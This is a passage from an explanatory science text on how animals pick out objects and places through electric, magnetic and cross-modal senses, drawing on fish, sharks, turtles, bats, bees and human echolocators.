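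For this to work, the shape of the image must depend on distance and little else. *The Electric Field of a Weakly Electric Fish*, a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, found that for simple objects the shape is largely independent of the object's size, conductivity and position along the body. But the rule may not hold everywhere on the skin. When Caputi and colleagues moved a sphere away from their knifefish's head, the image grew weaker but kept the same shape. On the fish's side, the image also widened, as the rule requires.

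Von der Emde and colleagues found in 1998 that elephantnose fish often judged a sphere to be further away than other objects at the same distance, as Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023) recount in *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape*. A sphere gives a lower ratio of slope to height than most objects, presumably because of its curvature. One possible reason, based on the sphere formula, is that the disturbance spreads as if from a point at the sphere's centre, which is further from the skin than its near surface, whereas a cube has a whole face at the nearer distance.

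Fish that trained for longer with a variety of objects stopped making the mistake. They may have learned to recognise spheres and correct for them. If so, they used an object's identity to work out its location, much as adult bats use learned pairings of echo strength and width.

A fish swimming past an object can also judge its distance by comparing the signal's rate of change with its peak size. A single receptor is enough for this.

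### Capacitance as a cue to life

Differences in resistance would let a fish tell metal from stone, but telling a worm from a stone is more useful. Living tissue has capacitance, meaning it stores electric charge, because its cells have thin membranes with conducting fluid on both sides. A capacitor lets fast changes in voltage through more easily than slow ones, so a worm alters both the shape and the strength of the fish's pulse, while a stone alters only the strength.

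The elephantnose fish compares the two effects. Researchers call the relation between them electric colour because, like a fruit's colour, it doesn't depend on the object's size, distance or position. Gottwald, Singh and colleagues recorded the electric colours of animals and plants and found in behavioural experiments that the fish use them to recognise prey (*Electric-Color Sensing in Weakly Electric Fish Suggests Color Perception*, 2018).

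Benda points out that the cue works only if the object's capacitance suits both the water's conductivity and the frequencies in the fish's discharge. Pedraja and Sawtell used a 6.8-nanofarad capacitor as a test object. Its impedance (opposition to alternating current) is about 78,000 ohms at 300 hertz and a tenth of that at 3,000 hertz, so it changes the balance of frequencies in a pulse. They also used a 10-microfarad capacitor, which has an impedance of about 50 ohms at 300 hertz and 5 ohms at 3,000 hertz. Both values are so low that the capacitor is just a good conductor to the fish.

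Capacitance is therefore a good sign that something in a river is alive, since few lifeless things in a river are likely to have the right amount of it, but an electronic component can have it too. It is also little help in telling where one living thing ends and another begins. Two worms of the same kind lying side by side have the same electric colour, so a fish could detect food without knowing how many worms there are.

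### When two objects make one image

Babineau and colleagues calculated how far apart two objects must be to produce separate peaks on the skin. They modelled the field of a brown ghost knifefish 21 centimetres long and placed two water fleas beside the middle of its body, each three millimetres across and 12 millimetres from the skin. The fleas produced a single peak until their centres were 14 millimetres apart, nearly five times their width.

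The required gap grows with distance from the fish. Elsewhere, Babineau and colleagues give a gap of nine millimetres for prey within the fish's natural detection range, presumably for prey closer to the skin. The objects' conductivity had little effect on the gap.

This is a more literal version of Weber's compass test, in which two points on someone's back feel like one. By the same measure, the fish's electric sense compares well with human touch, even though the fish isn't touching anything. On some parts of the body, people cannot distinguish points less than five centimetres apart.

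One object can also produce two peaks. Caputi and colleagues held a nail-shaped piece of metal, three millimetres thick, close to a fish's head. It gave one sharp peak when its point faced the skin, and two peaks, one at each edge, when its flat end faced the skin. In the model by Babineau and colleagues, a single peanut-shaped object made of two overlapping discs, each two centimetres across, also gave two peaks. A fish that counted peaks would therefore sometimes count too few objects and sometimes too many.

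A fish may still be able to tell two objects from one when their images merge, because the merged image is wider than that of a single object and the fish could learn the difference. But the model is two-dimensional and has no noise, and real signals would make the task harder. Babineau and colleagues proposed training fish to choose a pair of objects over a single one, then moving the pair closer together. This would test what the fish can do with the information in the image.

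Engineers have the same problem. Du and colleagues built an underwater sensor modelled on electric fish and moved it over a piece of steel and a piece of acrylic. When the pieces were less than 30 millimetres apart, the signal showed only the steel. This fits the sphere formula, in which a conductor has twice the effect of an insulator.

Blurring can also help a fish. Babineau and colleagues placed a row of plant-like discs three centimetres apart behind a water flea. The images of the discs merged into one broad hump, which the flea changed by at most about four percent. But when the fish swam back and forth, the flea stood out because its small bump moved along the skin while the hump stayed almost the same.

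When the plants were six centimetres apart, each began to produce its own signal as the fish moved, and these signals hid the flea. The fish can treat plants that are closer together as one background partly because its sense is too coarse to separate them, so sharper senses would make the flea harder to find. A person looking at the same scene would see separate plants and have to ignore them to find the flea.

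### Shape from movement

An electric image differs in shape from the object that causes it. The same cube gives a steeper image on the fish's flat side than on its curved head. Elephantnose fish can still learn to tell three-dimensional shapes apart, and Skeels and colleagues tested whether the fish do so by moving around the objects.

The researchers trained six fish to choose a sausage-shaped piece of aluminium over either a cube or a sphere of similar volume. Each object lay at the end of a channel between two barriers. In the test trials, they changed the width of the channels, which limited how much the fish could move in front of the objects.

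In timed trials, the fish chose correctly about 94 percent of the time when the channel was 15.9 centimetres wide. Accuracy fell to 91 percent at 12.7 centimetres, 82 percent at 9.5 and 71 percent at 6.3. As the channel narrowed, the fish also took longer to decide, averaging about seven seconds in the widest channel and 26 in the narrowest, and they swam more often from one object to the other.

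Skeels and colleagues didn't cover the fish's eyes, but they argue that vision probably doesn't explain the results. These fish see fine detail poorly and rely on the electric sense at close range, and the objects looked different from straight ahead at every channel width. The experiment also didn't measure the electric images, so it is unclear which changes in those images the fish used. Narrow channels could have made the task harder in other ways, but the results are what one would expect if the fish needed several views.

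If so, the fish combines images over time to form a shape that no single image shows. Which objects it can distinguish then depends on how it can move as well as on its receptors. This illustrates von Uexküll's point that an animal's actions belong to its Umwelt, and unlike his example of the oak tree, it has been studied experimentally.

### Prey under the sand

Sharks and rays also sense electric fields, but most of them don't produce a field to search with. They use jelly-filled organs in the skin, called the ampullae of Lorenzini, to detect fields that other animals produce. According to Benda, these organs can detect as little as 10 nanovolts in marine species.

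In *The Electric Sense of Sharks and Rays*, Kalmijn (1971) asked what these fish use their sensitivity to electric fields for. Earlier experiments had shown that the weak electric field of a plaice, a flatfish, can affect a small-spotted catshark and a thornback ray. Hungry sharks and rays make well-aimed attacks on flatfish buried in sand, but this alone doesn't show how they find their prey, because a buried fish still gives off smells and moves water as it breathes.

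Kalmijn therefore put a flatfish in a chamber made of agar, a jelly that conducts electric current but blocks other cues. The predators still responded to the fish. In the retrospective *A Biological Function for Electroreception in Sharks and Rays*, Hopkins credits Kalmijn's paper with establishing what the ampullae are for.

To a diver, the buried flatfish is part of the seabed, but the shark can pick it out because the fish has an electric field and the sand does not. A stone of the same size would give the shark nothing comparable to detect. An elephantnose fish could sense the stone if it were nearby, because the stone would disturb the field that the elephantnose itself produces. Passive sensing therefore picks out sources of electric fields, which in the sea are often alive, and may miss solid objects altogether. It also gives the shark more direct information about where to bite than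 about where the flatfish's edges are.

An electric fish can be a source for its neighbours in the same way. Its discharge reaches a neighbour's whole body, whereas a water flea affects only a small patch of skin. *Detection and localization of conspecifics in ghost knifefish* (Ramachandra, Milam and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of about 8,200 receptors to study how well a knifefish could detect such a signal and judge its direction. In the model, the dense receptors near the head made it much easier to detect another fish 35 to 50 centimetres in front, but hardly improved the estimate of its direction.

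### Using a neighbour's pulses

Active electrolocation rarely works beyond one body length. Pedraja and Sawtell asked whether elephantnose fish could sense further by using each other's pulses.

They began with a computer model. A fish's own pulse weakens on its way to an object, and the disturbance weakens again on its way back, so the image fades roughly with the fourth power of distance. If a neighbour is close to the object, its pulse is still strong there, and the image fades roughly with the square of the distance from the object to the fish that senses it. In the model, a neighbour extended the sensing range up to three times. A fish alone would need about a hundred times as much current to reach that range, close to the 81 times (three to the fourth power) that the fourth-power rule gives.

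An object's image usually fell on a similar part of the skin whichever fish produced the pulse, so a fish could judge where the object was without knowing exactly where its neighbour was.

Recordings from the hindbrains of four fish supported part of this result. Pedraja and Sawtell placed a second fish at right angles to each fish and moved a plastic cylinder around nearby. In the area that receives signals from the chin, the cylinder affected responses to the neighbour's pulses from further away than it affected responses to the fish's own pulses. The area for the head showed no such difference, as the model also predicted.

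In the behavioural experiments, five fish lived in a tank with 32 objects that the researchers could switch from insulating to conducting. A fish that notices such a change briefly speeds up its own pulses. The researchers used electrodes to imitate a neighbour's pulses, because a live companion's reactions could have alerted the fish to the change. With the electrodes on, the fish noticed changes in objects that they had seldom or never noticed before, and with electrodes spaced to imitate a larger neighbour, their detection range nearly tripled.

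Another experiment tested whether the fish could use artificial pulses to tell objects apart. Four fish got food for choosing a resistor and a mild punishment, a sound or a vibration, for choosing a capacitor. Using their own pulses, they did better than chance from the start of testing, presumably because these fish innately avoid objects with a large capacitance. In some trials, the two objects differed only for about ten milliseconds around the artificial pulse, so the fish couldn't use their own pulses to tell them apart. The fish did as well in these trials as when they used their own pulses.

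This is strong evidence that elephantnose fish can use pulses from outside their bodies, but weaker evidence that wild groups hunt or keep watch this way, because the behavioural tests used single fish in tanks. In the laboratory, however, fish under threat often stayed less than a body length apart for minutes at a time.

This makes it less obvious where a fish's sensing system ends. One view is that it ends at the skin, as usual. People see by sunlight but don't count the sun as part of the eye, and a neighbour's pulses could play the same role as sunlight. The experiments fit this view, because the fish used pulses from a pair of electrodes that weren't sensing anything themselves.

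Elephantnose fish adjust their pulses to each other, often answering a neighbour's pulse after 12 to 15 milliseconds. Pedraja and Sawtell suggest that this turn-taking may help both fish to sense, partly because it begins only when the neighbour's pulse is strong enough to be picked up by the receptors that detect objects. If they are right, the two fish work partly as one sensing system, with two emitters and two sets of receptors.

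Even if two electric fish sense with each other's pulses, each receives its own image and acts on it separately, so one may flee while the other stays. Each fish can therefore count as a separate agent even though the sensing system includes both. A fish's Umwelt would then vary with its company, since a neighbour's pulses could let it detect an object beyond the reach of its own.

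## What can a magnetic sense pick out?

As far as biologists know, animals use the magnetic sense to find out which way they are heading and where on Earth they are, not to find other animals or solid objects. Earth's magnetic field passes through flesh, water and most rock almost unchanged, so a turtle senses nearly the same field whether or not there is a shark beside it. An electric fish, by contrast, can find a stone because the stone disturbs the electric field around the fish.

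Magnetised objects change the field, but only close by. Lim, Goforth and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for cephalic magnetic map receptors in sea turtles*, measured the field of a magnetic bar five millimetres long. It was 29 microteslas at two millimetres, about as strong as Earth's near the equator, but negligible at three centimetres. Pigeons and ducks can learn to respond to an artificial local disturbance in the field, according to *Magnetoreception in birds*, so they can detect that something magnetic is nearby, which in nature would usually be a stretch of rock.

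### Compass and map

An animal has a magnetic compass if it uses Earth's magnetic field to keep a direction, and a magnetic map if it uses it to work out its position. Ansell's mole-rats, which live underground in Zambia, have a compass. In a round, featureless arena they tend to build their nests in the southeast, and Discover's *Animals Can Detect Earth’s Magnetic Field* reports that the nests shift when researchers shift the field.

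In *Magnetic maps in animal navigation*, Lohmann, Goforth and colleagues (2022) apply the word "map" to any use of the magnetic field to judge position. They say there is no evidence yet that any animal has a mental picture of the field. An animal with a magnetic map might know only that it is north of its destination, not how far north.

A magnetic map depends on properties of Earth's field that vary from place to place. Two of these are intensity, which is the field's strength, and inclination, which is the angle at which the field lines meet the ground. Inclination is zero at the magnetic equator and 90 degrees at the magnetic poles. A location's magnetic signature is its combination of intensity and inclination.

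### A circle that counts as one place

Suppose that Earth's field were a pure dipole, like the field of a small bar magnet at the planet's centre. Let λ be the magnetic latitude, the angle north or south of the magnetic equator, and let B₀ be the intensity at the magnetic equator. The horizontal part of the field then has strength B₀ cos λ and the vertical part 2B₀ sin λ. Dividing the vertical part by the horizontal part gives the inclination, I:

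tan I = 2 tan λ

Pythagoras's theorem gives the intensity, B:

B = B₀ √(1 + 3 sin² λ)

At a magnetic latitude of 30 degrees, 2 tan λ is about 1.155, so the inclination is about 49 degrees. The intensity is about 1.32 (√1.75) times its value at the magnetic equator.

Neither formula contains longitude, so every point on the circle 30 degrees north of the magnetic equator has the same signature. That circle is about 34,700 kilometres long, and an animal that relied on this sense alone would treat all of it as one place. Sensing both inclination and intensity wouldn't help, because within one hemisphere of a pure dipole each can be calculated from the other.

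Even a perfect sensor would fail on this circle because there is no difference in the field to detect, whereas a finer sense would help in Weber's compass test.

The sensor's precision does matter for telling north from south. Near 30 degrees, moving one degree of latitude changes the inclination by about 1.14 degrees. Red-spotted newts can detect a change of half a degree, which corresponds to about 49 kilometres in this idealised field. Yet newts have headed towards home after researchers moved them 23 to 42 kilometres, and Alpine newts have done so from less than ten kilometres away. Either newts can detect changes smaller than half a degree, or they also use something other than inclination.

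Earth's real magnetic field is irregular, so lines of equal inclination and lines of equal intensity run in somewhat different directions over much of the globe. Where they cross almost at right angles, each location in the region has its own combination of inclination and intensity, and an animal that senses both can tell eastern locations from western ones. In other regions the lines are nearly parallel, and sensing both properties adds little to sensing one.

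Magnetic minerals in the crust cause local anomalies in the Earth's magnetic field. Most are no more than one percent of the total field, but the field can change steeply across them. An animal that crawls along the ground might use one as a landmark, much as bats may use a spot with distinctive echoes. Anomalies weaken quickly with distance, so they probably matter less to a bird or turtle far above the rock.

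Beaches at similar latitudes on Florida's Atlantic and Gulf coasts have similar magnetic fields, although a turtle would have to swim around the peninsula to get from one to the other. Lohmann and colleagues report that genetic differences between loggerhead turtles at different nesting beaches in the southeastern United States increased with the difference in the beaches' magnetic fields, and had no significant relationship with the distance between them. One might have expected neighbouring beaches to have the most closely related turtles, since females return to nest in the region where they hatched.

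Some turtles probably nest on the wrong coast because it has the magnetic signature they are looking for. The evidence is only a correlation, but it held when the researchers accounted for geographic distance and environmental similarity.

Magnetic signatures also move, because Earth's field changes slowly over time. Nineteen years of records from Florida's Atlantic coast show that turtle nests became denser where the lines of equal inclination and intensity had moved closer together, and sparser where they had moved apart. This pattern is expected if turtles return to a signature. For the turtle, the place to nest would then have moved along the shore, though a person would say the beach had stayed where it was.

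### Moving turtles without moving them

Researchers study magnetic maps mainly through magnetic displacement. They keep an animal where it is and use electric coils to reproduce the magnetic field of another place. Smells, sounds and everything else about the test site stay the same, so if the animal changes direction, the change in the field must be the cause.

Lohmann and colleagues describe a series of such experiments on loggerhead hatchlings from Florida. The hatchlings swam in harnesses in a pool surrounded by coils. In the wild, these turtles spend their first years in a circular system of warm currents in the North Atlantic and can die if they drift out of it.

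The earliest experiments changed one property of the field at a time. When only inclination varied, hatchlings swam south-southwest at an inclination found on the northern edge of the current system and northeast at one found near its southern edge. When only intensity varied, they swam east at an intensity found near North Carolina and west at one found near Portugal. All these directions would help keep them in the warm water.

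Most of those combinations of inclination and intensity don't exist anywhere on Earth, so later experiments used combinations from real places. The fields of eight places along the migration route each led the hatchlings to swim in a suitable direction. Two of these places were at the same latitude on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Hatchlings swam southwest in the field from the eastern side and northeast in the field from near Puerto Rico, so they can distinguish at least some places at the same latitude. They had come straight from the nest and had never been in the sea, so they apparently inherited these responses.

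Older turtles use the magnetic field to head for a particular destination. Researchers caught young green turtles at feeding grounds on Florida's east coast and tested them nearby. Half experienced the field of a place 337 kilometres to the north and swam roughly south. The other half experienced the field of a place the same distance to the south and swam roughly north.

Fields from some places on the hatchlings' route did not make them swim in any particular direction. Models of the ocean currents suggest that a turtle can drift safely in those places. If these results are typical, a hatchling's magnetic map consists of places where it needs to turn, separated by water where it can drift. That fits von Uexküll's idea that an Umwelt is organised by what matters to the animal, although hatchlings may well detect fields that they don't respond to.

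### Signatures that turtles learn

When captive loggerhead turtles expect food, they raise their heads out of the water, open their mouths, flap their flippers and sometimes spin. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Dancing turtles unlock scientific discovery* (2025) describes a *Nature* study in which Kayla Goforth and colleagues used this "turtle dance" to test whether turtles can learn a magnetic signature.

Lim and colleagues describe one group in that study, 16 young loggerheads from eight nests. For two months, the turtles alternated daily between 40-minute sessions in a field that matched a place near Virginia and one that matched a place near Newfoundland. About half got food only in the Virginia field and the others only in the Newfoundland field. The researchers then filmed each turtle for 20 minutes in each field without food. Observers timed the dancing without knowing which field was on.

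The turtles danced more in the magnetic field where they had been fed. Lim and colleagues reanalysed the data from 15 of them, leaving out one that had become ill. They ranked the turtles from 1 to 15 by how much their dancing differed between the two fields. The ranks of the turtles that danced more in the food field added up to 104, out of a total of 120 for all the turtles (P = 0.005).

In *Disruption of the sea turtle magnetic map sense by a magnetic pulse* (2025), Mackiewicz, Glazener and colleagues found the same effect in 16 other turtles, using fields from near Haiti and near Turks and Caicos. These experiments all come from one laboratory, so it would be useful for another to repeat them.

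The dancing shows that turtles can distinguish two fields and remember which one came with food. It doesn't show that they treat a field as a place, since they might learn it as a dog learns a whistle. The green turtles are better evidence that fields represent places to them, because they swam as if they were somewhere else. Neither experiment shows how large an area turtles treat as one place. To find out, researchers could change the field that came with food in small steps and see when the turtles stop dancing.

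### The missing receptor

Nobody has identified the receptor for the magnetic sense with certainty in any animal. Magnetic fields pass through tissue, so the receptor could be almost anywhere in the body and need not be on the surface like an eye or an ear.

One proposed mechanism is a chemical reaction in cryptochrome, a protein in the retina. Light moves an electron within the protein and leaves a radical pair, two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. A magnetic field affects how the spins of these electrons change, and therefore what the reaction produces. This effect depends on the angle between the protein and the field, so it could work as a compass. Weak radio waves should disrupt the effect.

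Another proposal is that animals have tiny crystals of magnetite, an iron oxide, that turn like compass needles and activate a nerve cell. A brief, strong magnetic pulse could remagnetise the crystals and disrupt the animal's magnetic sense, but it shouldn't affect a radical pair for long.

The remaining candidate is electromagnetic induction, in which a conductor moving through a magnetic field acquires a voltage. A shark swimming at one metre per second straight across a field of 50 microteslas would experience about 500 nanovolts per centimetre. *Magnetoreception* reports that some aquatic animals can detect as little as five nanovolts per centimetre. The circuit would be completed by seawater for a shark, but can't be completed by air for a bird. *Myths in magnetosensation* suggests that the fluid-filled semicircular canals of the inner ear could instead form a circuit inside the body.

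Turtles may have two mechanisms for sensing magnetic fields. In Goforth and colleagues' study, radio waves disrupted turtles' ability to orient themselves but not to recognise a learned magnetic signature, which suggests that the compass uses radical pairs and the map does not. Mackiewicz and colleagues then exposed trained turtles to a five-millisecond pulse more than a thousand times stronger than Earth's field. The next day, the turtles danced less in the field they had learned to associate with food, as expected if they detect it with magnetite. A sham treatment with the same handling had no such effect. However, the pulse always came after the two control treatments, so a gradual decline is harder to rule out, and pulses can affect the body in other ways.

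To locate the map receptor, Lim and colleagues attached the small magnet described above to different parts of a turtle. Turtles danced less when the magnet was on the head, but not when it was on the middle or back of the shell. This only suggests that the receptor is in the head, because after a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between a magnet on the head and no magnet was borderline (P = 0.054).

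The evidence in pigeons points to induction. David Keays and colleagues at LMU Munich exposed pigeons to magnetic fields and mapped their brain activity. LMU's *Pigeons detect magnetic fields through their inner ear* (2025) reports strong activity in the vestibular nucleus, which is connected to the inner ear. Some inner-ear cells also have the same sensitive electric sensors that sharks use to detect prey. Keays calls this a "dark compass" because, unlike cryptochrome, it doesn't depend on light. This activity doesn't prove that pigeons use the signal to navigate. A stronger test would be to disable those cells and see whether the birds lose their way.

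A different team has since proposed that iron-rich immune cells in the pigeon's liver sense the magnetic field. National Geographic quotes one of the researchers as saying there are "many gaps in the chain of arguments".

The most serious setback concerns cryptochrome. Much of the evidence for its role in songbirds' magnetic sense is circumstantial, because researchers can't easily alter the genes of wild birds. Fruit flies seemed to offer a way round this problem. In a 2008 experiment, flies in a T-shaped maze avoided an arm with a magnetic field about ten times as strong as Earth's, but preferred that arm after researchers trained them to associate the field with sugar. Similar work linked the response to cryptochrome.

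Bassetto, Reichl and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for magnetic field effects on the behaviour of Drosophila*, repeated the experiment with an exact copy of the maze. Over four years they tested 97,658 flies in groups of about 100, and found that the flies neither preferred nor avoided the field. The flies did learn to associate smells with sugar, so the training method worked. In another 10,960 flies, the colour of the light affected climbing but magnetic fields did not.

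Bassetto and colleagues argue that the original result was a false positive. In the clearest difference, 44.5 percent of untrained flies chose the magnetic arm, compared with 58.5 percent of trained flies, but there were only 10 groups of untrained flies and 12 of trained flies. The original analysis treated each fly's choice as independent, although flies in a group can influence each other.

In *Magnetic field effects on behaviour in Drosophila*, Reppert (2024) defended the maze experiment and said that the published work as a whole still supports a magnetic sense in flies. In *Magnetic field responses in Drosophila*, Kyriacou (2024) reanalysed Bassetto and colleagues' climbing data and concluded that the flies had responded to the field. He also pointed to an independent laboratory that had replicated the climbing effect. Bassetto and colleagues used larger samples and blinded tests, which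 makes their result more convincing for the two behaviours they studied, but they did not repeat every fly experiment. According to The Transmitter's *Finally, a new route for the magnetic-sense field* (2026), the failed replication derailed 15 years of work.

The evidence that turtles and migratory birds respond to magnetic fields never depended on flies, so this doesn't undermine it. Eurasian reed warblers caught on the Baltic coast in spring headed northeast, towards their breeding grounds. Birds that researchers moved 1,000 kilometres east headed northwest, and so did birds that stayed on the coast but were exposed to the eastern site's magnetic field. The field alone was enough to make the birds correct their course, whichever receptor they used to detect it.

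But animals can often manage without a magnetic sense. Manx shearwaters can find their way home without one, according to the University of Oxford's *Homing shearwaters don’t need magnetic sense to navigate*. Results from green turtles are mixed. In *The Role of Geomagnetic Cues in Green Turtle Open Sea Navigation*, Benhamou, Sudre and colleagues (2011) note that turtles with a strong magnet on the head had trouble returning to a nesting site 100 kilometres away, while magnetically treated turtles on migrations of more than 2,000 kilometres did as well as untreated ones. So a turtle may recognise a place by its magnetic signature but still be able to reach it by other cues when that signature is disrupted.

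## Do different senses find the same objects?

Sight, touch, echolocation and the electric sense can all detect solid objects, so experimenters can test whether an animal that has learned to recognise an object through one of them will recognise it through another. The Irish philosopher William Molyneux posed a version of this question in the seventeenth century. He asked whether a person born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would, on gaining sight, be able to tell them apart just by looking.

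Cross-modal recognition is an animal's ability to recognise through one sense an object it learned through another, without further training. In a typical test, the animal learns to choose one of two objects using one sense. The experimenter then blocks that sense and makes the other available, usually without rewarding correct choices, so that the animal can't learn the answer during the test. If it still chooses correctly, what it learned was not tied to the first sense.

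### Elephantnose fish

The University of Bonn's *Small brain* (2016) describes such a test, which Sarah Schumacher and colleagues ran on ten elephantnose fish. Each fish chose between two chambers, one with a sphere behind its opening and the other with a cuboid, and got insect larvae for swimming to the correct shape. In complete darkness, the fish had to use their electric sense. To leave them only vision, the researchers used objects with the same electrical properties as the water.

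Fish that had learned the shapes with either sense could tell them apart with the other, as Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde (2017) recall in *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*. The objects had equal volumes, according to *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface*, so the fish could not have just chosen the larger one.

For the 2017 study, the researchers cast the electrically invisible objects from agarose, a jelly, and coloured them red because the cones in the fish's eyes absorb red light best. They could not measure any difference in resistance between the jelly and the tank water. A small mismatch would have mattered little, because a ball that conducted 10 percent better than the water would disturb the field only about 3 percent as much as a metal ball would, according to the formula for a small sphere in an electric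 field.

Five fish that learned by sight alone needed 31.5 days of training on average, while five that could also use their electric sense needed 12.5. But at close range, the fish trained with both senses became worse at telling the jelly shapes apart by sight, apparently because their electric sense indicated open water where their eyes detected an object. Schumacher and colleagues call this dominance of the electric sense "electrosensory capture".

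In the 2016 experiment, when the two senses conflicted, the fish relied on the electric sense alone within about two centimetres of an object and mainly on their eyes further away. Their eyes resolve only about three degrees, so a three-centimetre ball 57 centimetres away would fall within a single visual element.

Fish can recognise objects in a choice chamber through one sense after learning them through another. Schumacher (2018), in *From Perception to Cognition*, found that they could also use a landmark learned through one sense when only the other was available. The fish did not use the lateral line, which detects water movement, to recognise the objects.

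### Dolphins and bats

Researchers can separate a dolphin's senses more easily than a bat's, because a dolphin's clicks hardly pass from water into air. A dolphin can see an object held above the surface but can't echolocate it. According to Grunwald's doctoral thesis on bats, Pack and Herman (1995) had bottlenose dolphins match familiar objects between echolocation and vision. The dolphins did so easily in both directions, and a 1998 study found that they could also match objects they had never encountered.

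Matching a new object by eye goes further than sorting cylinders by wall thickness, which a dolphin could do by comparing echoes alone. The dolphin needs to have learned something from the echoes that also applies to what it sees.

The results for bats are mixed. In *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats*, Danilovich and Yovel (2019) studied Egyptian fruit bats, which have large eyes as well as sonar. The bats learned three-dimensional shapes by sight alone, even when they could also echolocate. They could tell a triangle from a cylinder in the light but not in total darkness. Yet after learning to classify some objects by echo, they could use that knowledge to recognise the same objects by sight.

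So information passed from echoes to sight, but the bats had not stored an echo version of the shapes they had learned in the light. This may have more to do with the training than with the senses, since a bat that can see two shapes has no need to learn how they sound. Danilovich and Yovel also found that the bats gave vision more weight when deciding where to fly and echolocation more weight when approaching an obstacle. As with the elephantnose fish, which sense they relied on more depended on distance.

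Transfer from echolocation to vision failed altogether in Grunwald's experiment with *Glossophaga soricina*, a small nectar-feeding bat. In the dark, three of four bats learned to tell a solid golf ball from a hollow practice ball with holes by echo, after 20,000 to 41,000 trials. Grunwald then lit the balls and used a clear plastic cylinder to limit the bats' access to echoes. All three bats' performance fell to chance. One bat immediately succeeded when it returned to the echo task, so it had not forgotten which ball brought food.

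Grunwald was cautious about interpreting the failure. The bats might have followed a single difference in the echoes without forming an idea of a ball. The two balls also had nearly the same outline, which is probably what bats rely on most when they look at something. The plastic cylinder gave the bats conflicting evidence, since they could see a ball but got an echo from a smooth wall.

The same species can fail to transfer learning even within one sense. In *Lack of generalization of object discrimination*, bats that had learned to tell objects apart by echo at one location did not spontaneously do so at another. An object's echo changes with the bat's angle of approach, so a bat that remembers particular echoes may not recognise the object from a new direction. Such a bat may not fully separate an object from the place where it learned to recognise it.

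### Bumblebees and people

*Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses* (Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka, 2020) describes an experiment in which bumblebees learned to distinguish cubes from spheres. Some learned by touch in the dark, and others by sight in the light, with a barrier that kept them from touching the objects. Each group could then tell the shapes apart with the other sense.

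The bees therefore have some information about shape that both senses can use. A bee might learn only that the rewarding object has corners, which it can both see and feel, without forming a picture of the whole cube. In Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense*, Solvi cautions that the result doesn't mean bees experience the world as people do.

People can also transfer information from echoes to touch, though not very well. In *Object recognition via echoes*, Teng, Danforth and colleagues (2024) tested 13 sighted people and five blind people who had each spent at least 10,000 hours echolocating with tongue clicks. Each blindfolded participant clicked at an object on a table, typically for 30 to 90 seconds, without touching it. The experimenter then set it down again beside a second object, and the participant felt both and said which one they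 had clicked at.

One set contained everyday objects such as a mug, a water bottle and a roll of packing tape, which differed in material as well as shape. The researchers built the other set from large toy bricks. These objects all had the same weight, material and volume, so only the arrangement of the bricks could distinguish them.

The blind participants averaged 61.7 percent correct on the everyday objects and 56.7 percent on the brick ones. Both results were better than chance (50 percent). The sighted participants averaged 57.0 and 54.4 percent, and the second figure was not distinguishable from guessing. Only one of the blind participants individually beat chance on both sets. The difference between the blind and sighted groups was not significant, although with five experts the study could have detected only a large difference.

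To estimate how much shape information the echoes carried, Teng and colleagues briefly showed blurred pictures of the brick objects to 22 sighted people, who then did the same touch test. The sighted people did about as well as the echolocators when the blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees. At half a metre, that much blur would smear a point into a patch about five centimetres wide. The echolocators could apparently transfer the rough distribution of an object's bulk from echoes to touch, but little of its detail.

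### Why different senses find the same edge

Different senses often find the same edge because the properties they measure all depend on what a thing is made of. An eye responds to reflected light, a fish's skin to electric current, an ear to sound and a hand to resistance. At the surface of a stone in a river, the material changes from water to rock within a fraction of a millimetre, so density, conductivity, reflectance and stiffness all change there too.

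Two senses agree more closely on where an edge is when the change from one material to the other is sharp. Suppose that each sense responds to a different property, and that both properties change steadily between the materials. One sense registers an edge when its property is 20 percent of the way through the change, and the other when its property is 80 percent of the way through. Across a surface 0.1 millimetres thick, they place the edge 0.06 millimetres apart, which no animal would notice. Where water gradually thickens into mud over ten centimetres, the riverbed has no single edge, and the two senses place it six centimetres apart.

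Animals may also fail to sense a gradual change. The Max Planck Society's *Hearing in 3D* reports that bats could detect closely spaced ripples only one or two millimetres high, but could not tell a smooth surface from one with widely spaced waves 32 millimetres high. It compares this to human vision, which is poor at detecting gradual changes in brightness across a scene.

Reliable pairings between properties also help a brain learn which signals belong together. *Information Is Where You Find It* describes a student project in which Michael Kalish trained a simple neural network to catch a ball, and varied how closely its visual input was correlated with where the ball would arrive. The network needed less training once the correlation passed 0.90, and far less once it passed 0.95. Animals may encounter correlations this strong every time they both see and touch the surface of a solid object.

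### Where the senses should disagree

If this explanation is right, two senses should disagree when an edge involves a large change in one property and little or no change in another. Glass is a familiar example. When light strikes a clear surface squarely, the fraction that reflects is

((n₂ − n₁) / (n₂ + n₁))²

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials. Air has an index of about 1 and glass about 1.5, so each surface of a pane reflects only 4 percent of the light. Sound follows the same formula, with acoustic impedance in place of the refractive index. The impedance of glass is about 30,000 times that of air, so more than 99.9 percent of the sound reflects. A bat that faces a window squarely gets a loud echo from something that a person may walk into.

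From an angle, the bat does no better than the person, just as with the upright metal plates. The bat fails because of the surface's shape and position, not its material.

Adult bats seem to hear foam but still fly into it. Walls are usually solid and reflect sound well. Foam is solid enough to stop a bat, but it contains so much air that it reflects little sound.

Schumacher and colleagues had to create such disagreements to test one sense at a time. The fish could see the edges of the jelly shapes but could not detect them with the electric sense. In some tests, the researchers also put clear plastic screens in front of the jelly, so a fish could see a sphere or a cross while its electric sense responded to a flat plate. To train other fish in the light with the electric sense alone, they covered metal shapes with black cotton hoods that let current through. The hoods gave both objects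 the same visible outline but left their electrical outlines different. In each case, the researchers predicted from the physics of the materials which sense would find the edge.

Chemical senses can respond to an object before the animal reaches its surface. When seawater freezes, it leaves salt behind, so the water just below the ice becomes saltier. A narwhal's tusk has fine channels that open to the sea, and *Information Is Where You Find It* recounts an experiment in which researchers alternately ran salt water and fresh water around the tusks of six males. The salt water raised their heart rates by 15 percent. The heart rates alone can't show that narwhals use this sense to detect ice. If they do, the signal comes from the water below the ice, whereas an echo comes from the ice itself. The narwhal could detect something overhead with either sense, but would perceive its lower boundary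 in a different place with each.

### What the transfer tests leave open

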